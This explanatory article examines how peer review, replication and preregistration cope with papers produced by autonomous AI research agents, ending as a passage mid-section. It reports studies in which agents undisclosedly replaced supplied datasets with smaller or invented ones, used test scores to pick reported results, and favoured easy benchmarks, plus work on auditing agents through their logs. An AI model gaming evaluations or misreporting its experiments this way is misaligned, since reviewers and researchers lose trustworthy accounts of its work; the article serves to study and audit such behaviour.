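# Peer Review and Replication of Experiments Run by Autonomous AI Agents

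## What do peer review and replication check, and what is an autonomous research loop?

In peer review, specialists read a research paper and advise a journal or conference on whether to publish it. Replication means repeating a study to find out whether its result holds. Scientists use both to separate sound findings from mistaken ones, and both developed around human researchers, who finish a study, write it up and can answer questions about it afterwards. Since about 2024, AI agents have begun to produce research papers too. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as running code or searching the web. An autonomous research loop is a cycle in which an agent proposes an experiment, runs it, reads the result and decides what to try next, with no person choosing each step.

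### What a reviewer sees

Peer review follows a similar procedure almost everywhere. The authors submit a manuscript, and an editor (at a conference, an area chair) sends it to a handful of reviewers who work in the field and are usually not paid for reviewing. The reviewers write comments and often give scores, the authors reply or revise, and the editor decides. In double-blind review, the authors and reviewers don't know each other's names.

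The reviewer works mainly from the manuscript, which describes the method, presents results in tables and figures, and gives the authors' interpretation of them. Authors in machine learning often attach code as well, but reviewers rarely have to run it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but does not ask them to verify every line. A reviewer can therefore judge whether the experiment, as described, would support the conclusion. The reviewer has to trust the authors that the experiment happened as described and that the tables hold its actual output, and also has to trust them about anything they tried and left out.

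Reviewers also often disagree. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS gave the same papers to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Both figures can be true because most submissions are rejected. If each committee accepts 25 papers in 100 and they disagree about 25, then half of each committee's acceptances are papers that the other rejected. One acceptance is therefore modest evidence of a paper's quality. It is weaker evidence about a system that writes papers cheaply, since the developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances.

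### Reproduction and replication

Reproduction means getting the reported numbers again from the same data and code. Replication means testing the same claim again with new data or a new experiment. Western University's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, which announces a large study of the question, distinguishes both from robustness, which is whether a different analysis of the same data gives the same answer.

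A failed reproduction points to a problem such as a coding mistake, a miscopied number or a missing file. A successful reproduction confirms only the calculations, so a result that arose by chance will still pass. Replication can expose a chance result, but it requires a new study, and a failed replication is harder to interpret. The first result may have been a false positive, the second may be a false negative, or the two studies may have differed in some unnoticed way.

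The best-known attempt to measure how often published findings replicate is *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), which repeated 100 psychology studies that three journals had published in 2008. For each study, a team picked a key result, asked the original authors for their materials and for comments on the replication plan, registered the plan publicly, and collected new data. Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported a statistically significant result, and 35 of those 97 (36%) were significant again when repeated. The average effect size, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

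"Significant" here means a p value of 0.05 or less. The p value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. The replications had an average statistical power of 0.92, meaning a 92% chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for, so bad luck does not explain the drop. *P in the right place* calculates that about 89 of the 97 should have been significant if all the original effects were real and accurately measured.

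Some replications failed because of the replicators' own errors. *Confounds in “Failed” Replications* documents several cases in which the original researchers found problems in the replication's data, and the replication was still counted as failed. The complaint is fair, but closing a gap of about 50 studies would take far more than a few such cases.

SCORE, a newer and broader project covering the social and behavioural sciences, found a higher rate. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), published in April, reports that 151 of 274 claims, or 55%, replicated with a significant result in the original direction. The rate depends heavily on the measure of success, and the thirteen measures in the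 same *Nature* paper gave rates from 29% to 75%. On reproduction, Rediff's *Landmark Study Assesses Reproducibility in Social and Behavioural Science Research* (2026) reports that the project could precisely reproduce the results of about half the papers. Western University adds that most results do reproduce when data and code are available, but that most papers still come without them.

### Preregistration and Registered Reports

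Selective publication explains much of why so many published results fail to replicate. *Examining reproducibility in psychology* (van Aert and van Assen, 2017) cites estimates that about 95% of published psychology papers contain a significant result in the predicted direction, while the average study had a power of between 0.35 and 0.47. At that power, fewer than half of studies should have succeeded even if every hypothesis tested had been true. The missing failures either went unpublished or became significant results during the analysis.

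The second route need not involve fraud. A researcher has to decide which participants to exclude, when to stop collecting data, which outcome to treat as the main one and which statistical model to fit. Each decision has several defensible answers, and methodologists call these choices "researcher degrees of freedom". Varying them until a significant result turns up is called p-hacking. Presenting a hypothesis that the data suggested as though it had come first is called HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known".

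Preregistration is the main remedy. Before collecting data, researchers file their hypotheses and analysis plan in a public registry that keeps a dated copy. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, traces the practice to clinical trials. The American registry for these trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 and now holds more than half a million entries. Psychologists and economists adopted preregistration later, and OSF Registries, which serves many fields, now holds more than 100,000 entries. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, but that comparison alone does not show that preregistration is the cause.

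The plan separates confirmatory analysis, which tests a hypothesis fixed in advance, from exploratory analysis, which searches the data for patterns worth testing. Science needs both, and preregistration still allows exploration. But publishing an exploratory finding as a confirmatory one is misleading, because a p value has its ordinary meaning only if the data played no part in choosing the test.

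In a Registered Report, peer review starts before the study is done. The authors submit the question, method and analysis plan, and reviewers criticise these while the authors can still change them. If the plan is good enough, the journal provisionally accepts the paper before anyone knows the results. The authors then do the study, and the reviewers check that they followed the plan and labelled any additions. Because the journal won't reject the paper for a dull result, the authors have less reason to search for an exciting one.

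Until recently, money also limited how many variations of an experiment researchers could try. Vaccaro points out that they had to recruit and pay human participants, whereas one more trial with an AI agent takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro is writing about experiments in which AI agents replace the human participants, but the point about cost also applies to much of the computational research that agents now carry out themselves.

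### Inside an autonomous research loop

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) counts a system as an autonomous research agent if it carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. Some systems cover a single stage, such as generating ideas, but the ones that matter most for peer review start with a topic and produce a manuscript.

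The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers, is the best-known of these. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. The more autonomous one works roughly as follows.

1. A person supplies a broad topic. A language model drafts research proposals, each with a hypothesis, searches databases of published papers and revises its ideas to avoid repeating existing work.
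2. For a chosen proposal, a model writes a plan for one experiment and the Python code to carry it out. The harness, meaning the software that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls, executes the code. If the code crashes, the harness stores the error message and marks the run as buggy.
3. If the code works, it saves its measurements to files, and the system plots them. A second model that can read images criticises the plots and may also mark the run as buggy.
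4. The system picks several earlier runs to repair or improve, and goes round again. It does this through four stages: a first feasibility test, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations (runs that remove one component to see what it contributed). At the end of each stage a model acting as evaluator selects the most promising run, and the next stage starts from there.
5. A model writes the paper from the accumulated notes and plots, and an automated reviewer scores it.

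Each run leaves a fairly full record behind, failures included. Its parts have different origins.

| Record | What produces it |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis and plan | A language model |
| Experiment code | A language model |
| Error messages and running time | The harness and the Python interpreter |
| Measurements, such as accuracy | Code that a language model wrote |
| Verdicts on runs and choice of the best | Mostly language models acting as critics and evaluators |
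| Notes on the results | A language model |
| The paper | A language model, working from the notes |

Only the error messages and running times come from software that the model did not write. The accuracy figure comes from a script written by the same system that will later write the paper, so it is not an independent measurement. By design, the run that seeds the final stage has already been selected over other runs in three rounds. This is sensible engineering, but it is also post-hoc selection, which means choosing what to carry forward after seeing the results.

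Other loops are far simpler. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave off-the-shelf coding agents short written guidelines and let a single agent do everything. The agent left a workspace containing logs and separate files for the idea, the plan and the results. Such records are not always released with the paper. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance choices) or the execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

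### How far the loops have come

In 2025 Lu and colleagues submitted three papers written by their AI Scientist system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the team then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The journal *Nature* received their account of the system in July 2025, accepted it in February 2026 and published it on 25 March 2026.

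One acceptance out of three submissions is weak evidence of quality, because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. At that rate, at least one of three average workshop papers, judged independently, would be accepted 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). People had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, though they did not edit the papers. The team's researchers judged that none of the three met the standard of the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* reports that each paper took about 15 hours and cost an estimated $140.

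In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported on 117 papers that three agents wrote across 13 areas of computer science, at roughly $9 each. None of the papers met the standard of a top venue. An automated reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave the best agent, Claude Code, an average score of 5.45, about the same as the average human submission to ICLR 2025 (5.42). But that reviewer is a poor judge of quality, since it scored accepted and rejected human papers only a quarter of a point apart. When other AI reviewers could also open the code and logs, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85.

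Two months later, Kirgis and colleagues tried a harder test. They gave agents the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, with six days and $3,000 in model credits per paper, and asked original authors to review the agents' papers. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and did all the engineering. The reviewers clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Some bias is likely because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers in mind, and two papers are a small sample.

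In one of those reviews, David Africa, a co-author of one of the original papers, wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". The team checked the logs and code and found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented its experiments. An agent can therefore report its runs honestly and still get a result that comes from choices made along the way.

Both studies tested models that newer ones have since overtaken, and the most recent figures come from a company measuring its own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code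 that serves finished models. OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). These tasks are pieces of research, not whole papers, but the volume is large. The same article reports 5.7 working days of agent labour per researcher per calendar day.

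Conferences and workshops have begun to set different rules for AI-written papers. ICLR's senior workshop chair for 2026 told Scientific American that the main conference bars purely AI-written papers and requires authors to state how they used AI. A workshop at NeurIPS (2026) has a track for AI-led papers and a public trial of AI reviewing.

### Forty settings in one night

A small invented example illustrates the differences between these checks. It closely resembles a real system, Andrej Karpathy's Auto-Research, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a single agent that repeatedly edits one training file and scores each change on held-out data.

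Suppose a researcher leaves an agent running overnight to find a training setting that beats the default for a small image classifier. The agent draws up 40 candidates, such as different learning rates and batch sizes. None of them has any real effect on accuracy. For each candidate, the agent trains the model several times with the new setting and several times with the default, using a fresh random seed for each run, and computes a p value for the improvement. It then picks the smallest p value, 0.02 for setting 17, and writes a paper reporting that setting 17 improves accuracy, without mentioning the other 39 settings.

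Every number in that paper is correct. But a useless setting has a 1 in 20 chance of passing the 0.05 threshold, so testing 40 of them produces two false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. A reviewer who reads the manuscript sees one properly repeated comparison with a p value below 0.05. Someone who reproduces the work by running the same code with the same seeds gets 0.02 again. A replicator who trains the models afresh will fail to find the effect 19 times in 20, but this check happens only if someone thinks the claim is worth the computer time.

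The agent could also have treated the night's work as exploratory, then committed to running only one more test of setting 17, with new seeds, and reporting the result either way. The chance of announcing a false improvement would then have been at most 5%.

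## Why do review and replication have no place for records of machine-run experiments?

An agent that tries 40 settings overnight normally leaves a log of all 40. Anyone who read the log would see that a result from setting 17 was the luckiest of the 40. But conferences don't ask authors to submit the log, reviewers aren't required to read it, and replicators have to ask the authors for it and may not get it. Journals, conferences and registries took their present form when people ran the experiments, and they depend on several things that are true of people but not of research loops.

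### A short paper, hundreds of runs

Reviewers judge the paper itself. Three leading machine-learning conferences, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, don't require them to read appendices or supplementary files. ICML allows eight pages of main text, and authors have to put anything critical there. NeurIPS and ICLR allow nine pages.

Eight pages are enough to describe a few experiments, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran hundreds. A paper about that much work can report only a selection, and whether the result means anything often depends on how the agent chose what to include. Human researchers select too, and their abandoned attempts may survive only in a notebook or in someone's memory. An agent's log could give reviewers a fuller record than human researchers ever have.

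### One form for one study

Preregistration is designed for a person who files one form per study. Even a week spent on the form is a small part of a project whose data take months to collect. When an AI agent runs experiments in a loop, the form could take longer than the experiment. *Symposium* (2026), which describes software for recording the work of AI agents in small research communities, predicts that one researcher's agent will generate and test dozens or hundreds of hypotheses in a day. At 100 a day, a thousand such agents would need 100,000 registrations daily, about as many as OSF Registries has ever collected.

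An agent could fill in the forms itself. The main obstacle is that a registry entry is useful because a reader can compare one plan with one paper, and an agent can register many plans. If it registers 100 and its paper cites only the plan that worked, the paper looks confirmatory but is no more reliable than the paper about setting 17. The reader would need to see the other 99 plans.

### Someone to question

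Reviewers can ask authors questions. At NeurIPS, authors may answer each review in up to 10,000 characters, and a discussion follows. Reviewers believe the answers partly because a scientist caught lying may lose their reputation or job.

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026), a position paper that appeared at ICML in July, argues that this arrangement fails when an agent has done the work. The paper concedes that people can't fully explain their own reasoning either. Scientists still accept each other's explanations because someone who keeps giving bad ones loses credibility, the community can expel people for misconduct, and colleagues can keep asking questions. An agent has no reputation or career to lose. It will answer questions, but its answers may not describe what led it to drop a run or prefer one measure of success over another.

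Science has changed its checks before. *Nature* made outside refereeing compulsory only in 1973, and large collaborations introduced contribution statements when papers began to list thousands of authors. Mo points out that after each of these changes, a person could still answer for the work. Mo proposes replacing that person with a record that the research tools generate automatically during the work, since nobody can document 10,000 overnight configurations afterwards. The record would link each conclusion to the experiments and data behind it and include the model version, prompts, settings and random seeds.

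The record of a machine-run experiment would not have to explain the model's inner workings. Mo bases this on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how scientists arrive at an idea and how they justify it. The chemist August Kekulé said the structure of benzene came to him in a dream, but that doesn't count against the structure, because the evidence came later. In the same way, an agent's hypothesis can come from anywhere as long as people can follow the evidence for it.

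Mo accepts that the humans who submit papers should stay accountable, but the threat of punishment by a conference only makes them more careful. It doesn't tell them what happened in the experiment. A reviewer who asks a human experimenter why run 212 is missing is asking someone who was there. Someone who started an agent on Friday and read its paper on Monday has to look up the answer in the log, and the reviewer could do that too.

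Mo's forecast is weaker than this argument. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that the length of the tasks that agents complete with 50% reliability was doubling every seven months, and more recently every four. Mo extends the trend for five years, holds human checking capacity constant, and concludes that the gap between scientific output and verification could grow to roughly 250 to 30,000 times its current size. These figures don't measure the gap, because they are based on task length rather than the number of results that need checking.

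Mo also doubts that AI can do the checking, because someone would then have to check the AI. This is a problem for judgements, such as whether a comparison was fair, but much less so for recomputing a table from raw files, which an ordinary program can do. Mo's own scheme starts with automated checks, adds human inspection of random samples and flagged items, and saves full human review for high-stakes claims.

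Much of the software for keeping such records already exists. Mo names Weights & Biases and MLflow, which engineers use to track training runs. But no major journal requires authors to submit traces, the step-by-step logs of what an agent did, so authors have little reason to prepare them for outsiders.

### Research that nobody submits

Peer review also depends on researchers wanting to publish. University scientists generally do, because they need publications to get jobs and grants. A company that uses a result to improve its next model doesn't need to publish it, and publishing might help its competitors. OpenAI has estimated how much research its agents do inside the company, but outsiders have those estimates only because OpenAI chose to release them.

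Journals and conferences have no authority over research that companies don't submit to them. Even if they required complete run records from every author, a company could still use unreviewed results to decide how to train its models. Only a regulator, a customer or the company itself could require it to show the records behind those results to outsiders.

### Cheap ideas and slow tests

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay that draws on interviews with ten of the company's own researchers and engineers, describes a different shortage, in laboratory testing. Agents have made hypotheses easy to produce, but testing them in a laboratory is still slow and expensive. In one of its examples, Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis. He picked two candidates, and DeepMind's Co-Scientist agent picked three. In tests on live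 human liver cells, two of the agent's drugs helped and neither of Peltz's did.

A single success reported by the tool's maker isn't enough to tell how often this happens. But every candidate still had to be tested in the laboratory, whoever proposed it, so faster ideas don't automatically mean faster science. Automation can speed up testing only so much, because cells take time to grow. Google DeepMind therefore wants governments to invest in experimental facilities and automated laboratories.

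In machine learning, the experiment is a program that the agent can run. Tests are plentiful, but too few people can check whether they were sound and whether the agent reported them fairly. DeepMind comes closer to addressing this problem with its suggested "Human-AI Interaction Cards", short records of the prompts and outputs behind a paper's key insights. A card would help a reviewer see where an idea came from, but it would not show that the idea was the best of 40 unless the author chose to include the other 39.

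### arXiv's bans and its monthly cap

The strain is easiest to measure at arXiv, the free online archive where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers, usually before peer review. Its volunteer moderators check that submissions are on topic and meet basic scholarly standards, which is much less than a peer reviewer does. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the number of submissions for three Septembers:

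| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. There were also almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026. These totals include all papers, from those written without AI to those written entirely by it, so they don't show how many came from autonomous loops.

arXiv tried several restrictions before it limited numbers. According to Gault (2026), it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science in late 2025, and in January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. In May it announced a one-year ban for all the authors of any paper that contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a language model's output. CERN Courier (2026) lists citations of papers that don't exist and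 leftover comments from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. Moderators must flag and verify the evidence, and authors can appeal, as Maruccia (2026) explains. A banned author has to publish in a reputable peer-reviewed venue before returning.

Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). An article in ScienceAlert (2026) objects that one careless author could get hundreds of collaborators banned, and that arXiv has no equivalent penalty for poor evidence or illogical arguments. The second objection matters more for machine-run experiments, because the ban would not apply to the invented paper about setting 17 if its references were perfect and it contained no stray chatbot remarks.

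Since 1 October, arXiv has also limited each submitter to two submissions per calendar month, with no more than three active at a time. Boboris says there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could produce papers, and moderators only had to restrain people who went far above it. AI tools have made that limit uncertain. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what good practice with AI is. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault that a fairly small share of authors was taking a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers could wait days or weeks.

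Avasthi (2026), an advocate of preprints, replies that how much science enters the record now depends on how much time volunteers have. If a small share of authors causes the trouble, Avasthi argues, arXiv could act against them, but the cap also restricts a student posting thesis chapters and a laboratory that finishes three papers at once. The cap is also easy to evade. It counts only the person who submits the paper, so a paper mill (a business that sells papers) can rotate its submitters. Avasthi would let papers through quickly if they link their claims to data, code and a history of the work, and hold the others for a closer look.

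arXiv's position is stronger than Avasthi allows. Volunteers' time was already rationing submissions through delays, and the cap at least spreads the burden more evenly. Avasthi's alternative would need tools that arXiv doesn't have yet, and someone would have to make sure that the histories were genuine.

But the cap has a drawback for agent research, because it encourages authors to publish selectively. Avasthi notes that arXiv hopes it will push authors to send only their strongest work. An author whose agents produce ten results a month, but who can submit only two, will probably send the two most striking. The cap also limits papers, not experiments, so each of the two could still be the best of 1,000 runs.

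### What the conferences ask for

Conferences can demand more than arXiv does because their reviewers assess the science. The three large machine-learning conferences currently have the following rules.

| Conference | Use of AI in the research | Code | Traces, number of runs or a prior plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | Authors encouraged to explain notable uses | Encouraged, and counts in the decision | No requirement |
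| ICLR 2027 | Disclosure section required | Encouraged | No requirement |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Description expected if AI is an important, original or non-standard part of the method | Encouraged | No requirement, though the checklist touches on unreported work |

ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* has the most detailed disclosure rule. It requires authors to state whether AI proposed or refined hypotheses, designed experiments, implemented methods or interpreted results. It only recommends disclosure for other tasks, including suggesting experimental parameters and writing code. The setting 17 paper could therefore comply by truthfully stating that an AI system designed the experiments and interpreted the results, without telling reviewers about the other 39 settings.

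NeurIPS requires authors to report some uses of language models, for example in a paper about a language model that serves as a search method. They don't have to mention basic help with code. Authors must also complete a checklist on matters such as reproducibility and ethics. In the 2022 checklist, NeurIPS asked whether they had included the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce the main results, including the exact command.

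In recent years the checklist's guidance has also asked authors to disclose whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, for instance on failed ones. None of the three conferences comes closer to asking about missing runs. But a reader can't tell from the amount of computing how many runs there were, what the agent tried, or why it dropped a result. NeurIPS tells reviewers that answering "no" to some checklist questions is typically not grounds for rejection. It also collects a separate report on computing use but doesn't use it in reviewing.

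All three conferences hold the human authors responsible for the whole paper. ICML backs this up with penalties. Its programme chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, warn in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that the conference may reject every submission by any author involved in submitting low-quality AI-generated papers, or large numbers of papers with small variations on one theme. ICLR allows at most 20 papers per author, citing the strain on reviewing. Both measures deal with the number of papers, as arXiv's cap does. The NeurIPS (2026) track for position papers requires authors to write the text substantially themselves, but this rule does not cover who ran an experiment.

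AAMAS, a smaller conference on autonomous agents, asks for somewhat more. Under its *POLICY on AI-ASSISTED TECHNOLOGIES*, authors who used AI to create hypotheses or design experiments should give the prompt, the tool and its version. The prompt may explain most of what happened when a chatbot answered one question, but it is only the starting instruction for an agent that works for days.

None of the three large conferences requires a trace, a count of runs or a plan made in advance. They ask which tasks AI performed and establish who is responsible for errors. There are practical reasons not to ask for more. A NeurIPS author can upload only one supplementary file of up to 100 megabytes, which may be too small for the output of hundreds of runs, and unpaid reviewers have no agreed way to read such material. Mo notes that nobody has worked out how to peer review a trace.

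Organisers can collect records of machine-run experiments when they want them. Hugging Face's *Instructions & Tutorial for Authors* invites people to have agents reproduce ICML 2026 papers. Each agent produces a logbook of its attempt, and the organisers judge the published logbooks. The conference does not require such logbooks for the original experiments.

### Why mathematics has an easier time

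Mathematicians can sometimes check a result without a record of how it was produced. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an agent can write a theorem and its proof, and a small core program then checks that every step follows from the axioms and the steps before it. Google DeepMind treats mathematics and computer science as the main exceptions to the validation bottleneck it describes, because a computer can do this kind of checking.

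A proof check also makes post-hoc selection harmless. If an agent attempts 10,000 proofs and submits only the one that Lean accepts, the theorem is still true. But reporting only the smallest p-value from 10,000 experiments is misleading, so a reviewer of an experiment needs to know about the discarded attempts.

Mo gives an earlier example from knot theory. DeepMind's neural networks found patterns that suggested new conjectures, and human mathematicians proved them. Nobody could see how the networks had found the patterns, but this didn't matter once there was a proof.

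People still have to confirm that the formal statement in Lean matches the paper's claim, because Lean will also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Some parts of mathematics have not yet been formalised. For these, Google DeepMind built Aletheia, which pairs a proof generator with a verifier that checks the proofs in ordinary language. In February 2026 Aletheia solved six of ten unpublished research problems in a week. Thang Luong, who led the project, predicts "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

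Someone may also sign a correct proof that they did not find. Torres (2026), in *No. 028*, summarises a warning by the mathematician Eric Dolores-Cuenca that paper mills will use AI to solve important problems and sell the solutions to researchers, who will submit them as their own. Lean would accept these proofs because it cannot check who found them.

Some results in computing share part of this advantage. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve agent searches for better algorithms by scoring thousands of candidates, and anyone can run the best one to see whether it is faster. The number of failed candidates matters little if the program works on new inputs. But the claim that setting 17 improves accuracy is about future training runs, so no program can confirm it from the paper alone. A reviewer would need either a new experiment or a reliable account of the old ones.

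## What does a finished paper hide about the experiments an agent ran?

The paper about setting 17 doesn't mention that the agent tested 40 settings, and a reader can't interpret its p value without knowing that. At the 5% significance level, 40 independent tests of useless settings have an 87% chance of producing at least one false positive. The chance is 40% after 10 tests, 51% after 14 and 99.4% after 100.

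The p value of 0.02 is also unremarkable. If all 40 settings were useless, the smallest p value would still be 0.02 or lower 55% of the time (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). A reader who knew about all 40 tests could apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. The threshold would fall from 0.05 to 0.00125, and the p value for setting 17 would be 16 times too high.

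The 87% figure assumes that the 40 comparisons are independent, as they are in the example because the agent trained new default models for each one. If it had compared all 40 settings with the same few default runs, and those runs happened to score poorly, many settings would have looked good together. The chance of at least one false positive would then be lower than 87%, although the average number would still be two.

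Selecting which result to report misleads readers even when the effect is real. If setting 17 did help slightly, the agent would be most likely to pick it on a night when luck exaggerated the improvement, so the benefit reported in the paper would be too large.

The manuscript looks sound because the one comparison it reports was done properly. Setting 17 won because of lucky seeds, but rerunning the code with the same seeds won't reveal that. The seeds fix the chance parts of training, such as the model's starting weights and the order of the examples, so the rerun reproduces the result. In a study of an existing dataset, even new seeds may change nothing, because the chance pattern is in the data. A checker would need new data or a record of the other analyses.

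### A puzzle that no model had seen

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for this kind of selection in two systems: Agent Laboratory, an open-source research agent that can work with or without human feedback, and The AI Scientist v2, the more autonomous version of Sakana AI's system. They also tested for three other faults: choosing easy benchmarks (datasets for comparing methods), letting test data leak into training, and reporting whichever measure of success looks best.

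Luo and colleagues invented a task because a model may have seen the answers to any public benchmark during its training. In Symbolic Pattern Reasoning, each example is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule labels a row "accept" only if it meets all of several conditions, such as having exactly three triangles, a red symbol in fourth place and an even number of squares. Otherwise the label is "reject". The agent's project was to develop a method that learns to sort the rows correctly. Because the researchers controlled the rules and the data, they could test for one fault at a time.

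In the benchmark test, each agent had to choose four of 20 datasets, which had random five-letter names and came from five tiers of difficulty. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list 82% of the time, whatever the order, which is careless but doesn't favour easy datasets. The AI Scientist v2 did favour easy datasets when it could see the best previous score on each one. The easiest tier then made up 47% of its selections, compared with 18% when it couldn't see the scores.

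To test for leakage, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that didn't use those labels could then score only about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that the system had used them. Neither system had, but The AI Scientist v2 scored 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in a fourth because it had replaced the supplied dataset with a smaller or invented one. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two of its 20 runs, and the reason recorded in its log was faster training or prototyping. It didn't disclose the change in either paper, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes failed to disclose it too.

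The third test used two new measures of accuracy. One gave more weight to rows with many different shapes, and the other to rows with many different colours. The researchers corrupted the test labels so that one measure gave a worse score than the other, then checked which one each system reported. They found no sign that either system favoured the measure with the better score. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where the prompt listed it first, and both measures in 17 of the 20 runs where the prompt listed it second. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used something else, such as a measure of its own.

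The fourth test is closest to the case of setting 17. Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts: training data to fit a model, validation data to compare versions of it, and test data for one final measurement. Using the test data to choose between versions spoils that measurement. From each of 20 projects, Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on all three parts. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate on training and validation data had the worst test score, and ran the system's own selection step to pick a winner. If the selection step didn't use test scores, reversing them would not change its choice.

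| Candidate picked | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 trials, so chance can't explain the shift. Both systems used the test scores to choose what to report or develop further. The experiment doesn't measure how much this selection inflates the published results. With five equally good candidates, about 70% accuracy and 10,000 test examples, picking the best would add roughly half a percentage point at most. The inflation is larger when an agent picks from hundreds of runs or uses a small test set.

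These results cover two systems from 2025, and in these tests The AI Scientist v2 used OpenAI's o3-mini to write code, a model that is long out of date. Newer models may be less likely to invent a dataset or to take the first four items on a list. The selection problem depends less on the model, because the developers built a selection step that could read the test scores.

### What an auditor can find in the log

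Luo and colleagues also tested whether an outside checker could catch the four faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 cases, half with the fault and half without. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify each case twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, trace and code.

| Fault | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with trace and code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
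| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the paper alone was almost useless to this auditor. With the trace and code, the auditor caught 67% of post-hoc selection cases, up from 32% with the paper alone. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the trace and code for AI-generated papers.

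Data leakage and misuse of measures were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted them by hand and, for leakage, edited the logs to match. Inserted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the 74% may overstate how well an auditor would do on real papers. The auditor also raised a false alarm on 30% of the clean cases. If one real paper in ten had a given fault, the auditor would correctly flag 78 papers out of 1,000 and wrongly flag 270. These flags could help an editor decide which logs a person should read, but they would be a poor basis for rejecting papers.

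Later tests also support giving auditors the logs. Zhang and colleagues' AI reviewers marked Claude Code's papers down once they could open its workspace. *DiscoveryAgent* (November 2026) describes a research agent with its own audit agent. Its developers took 50 claims from each of three systems, including their own, and asked AI auditors to find the incorrect ones and cite evidence from the trace. Auditors did worse on the other two systems' traces, where the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. The developers were testing their own product, and they changed the auditor as well as the kind of trace, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of better organisation. Still, it suggests that an auditor may miss evidence even when the log is complete.

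No auditor can find what the log leaves out, and Luo and colleagues list this among the limits of their method.

### Opposite conclusions from the same data

In the setting 17 example, the agent lists its 40 candidates before it sees any results. An agent analysing a dataset usually has more freedom, because each result can influence what it tries next. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) recorded that process from start to finish.

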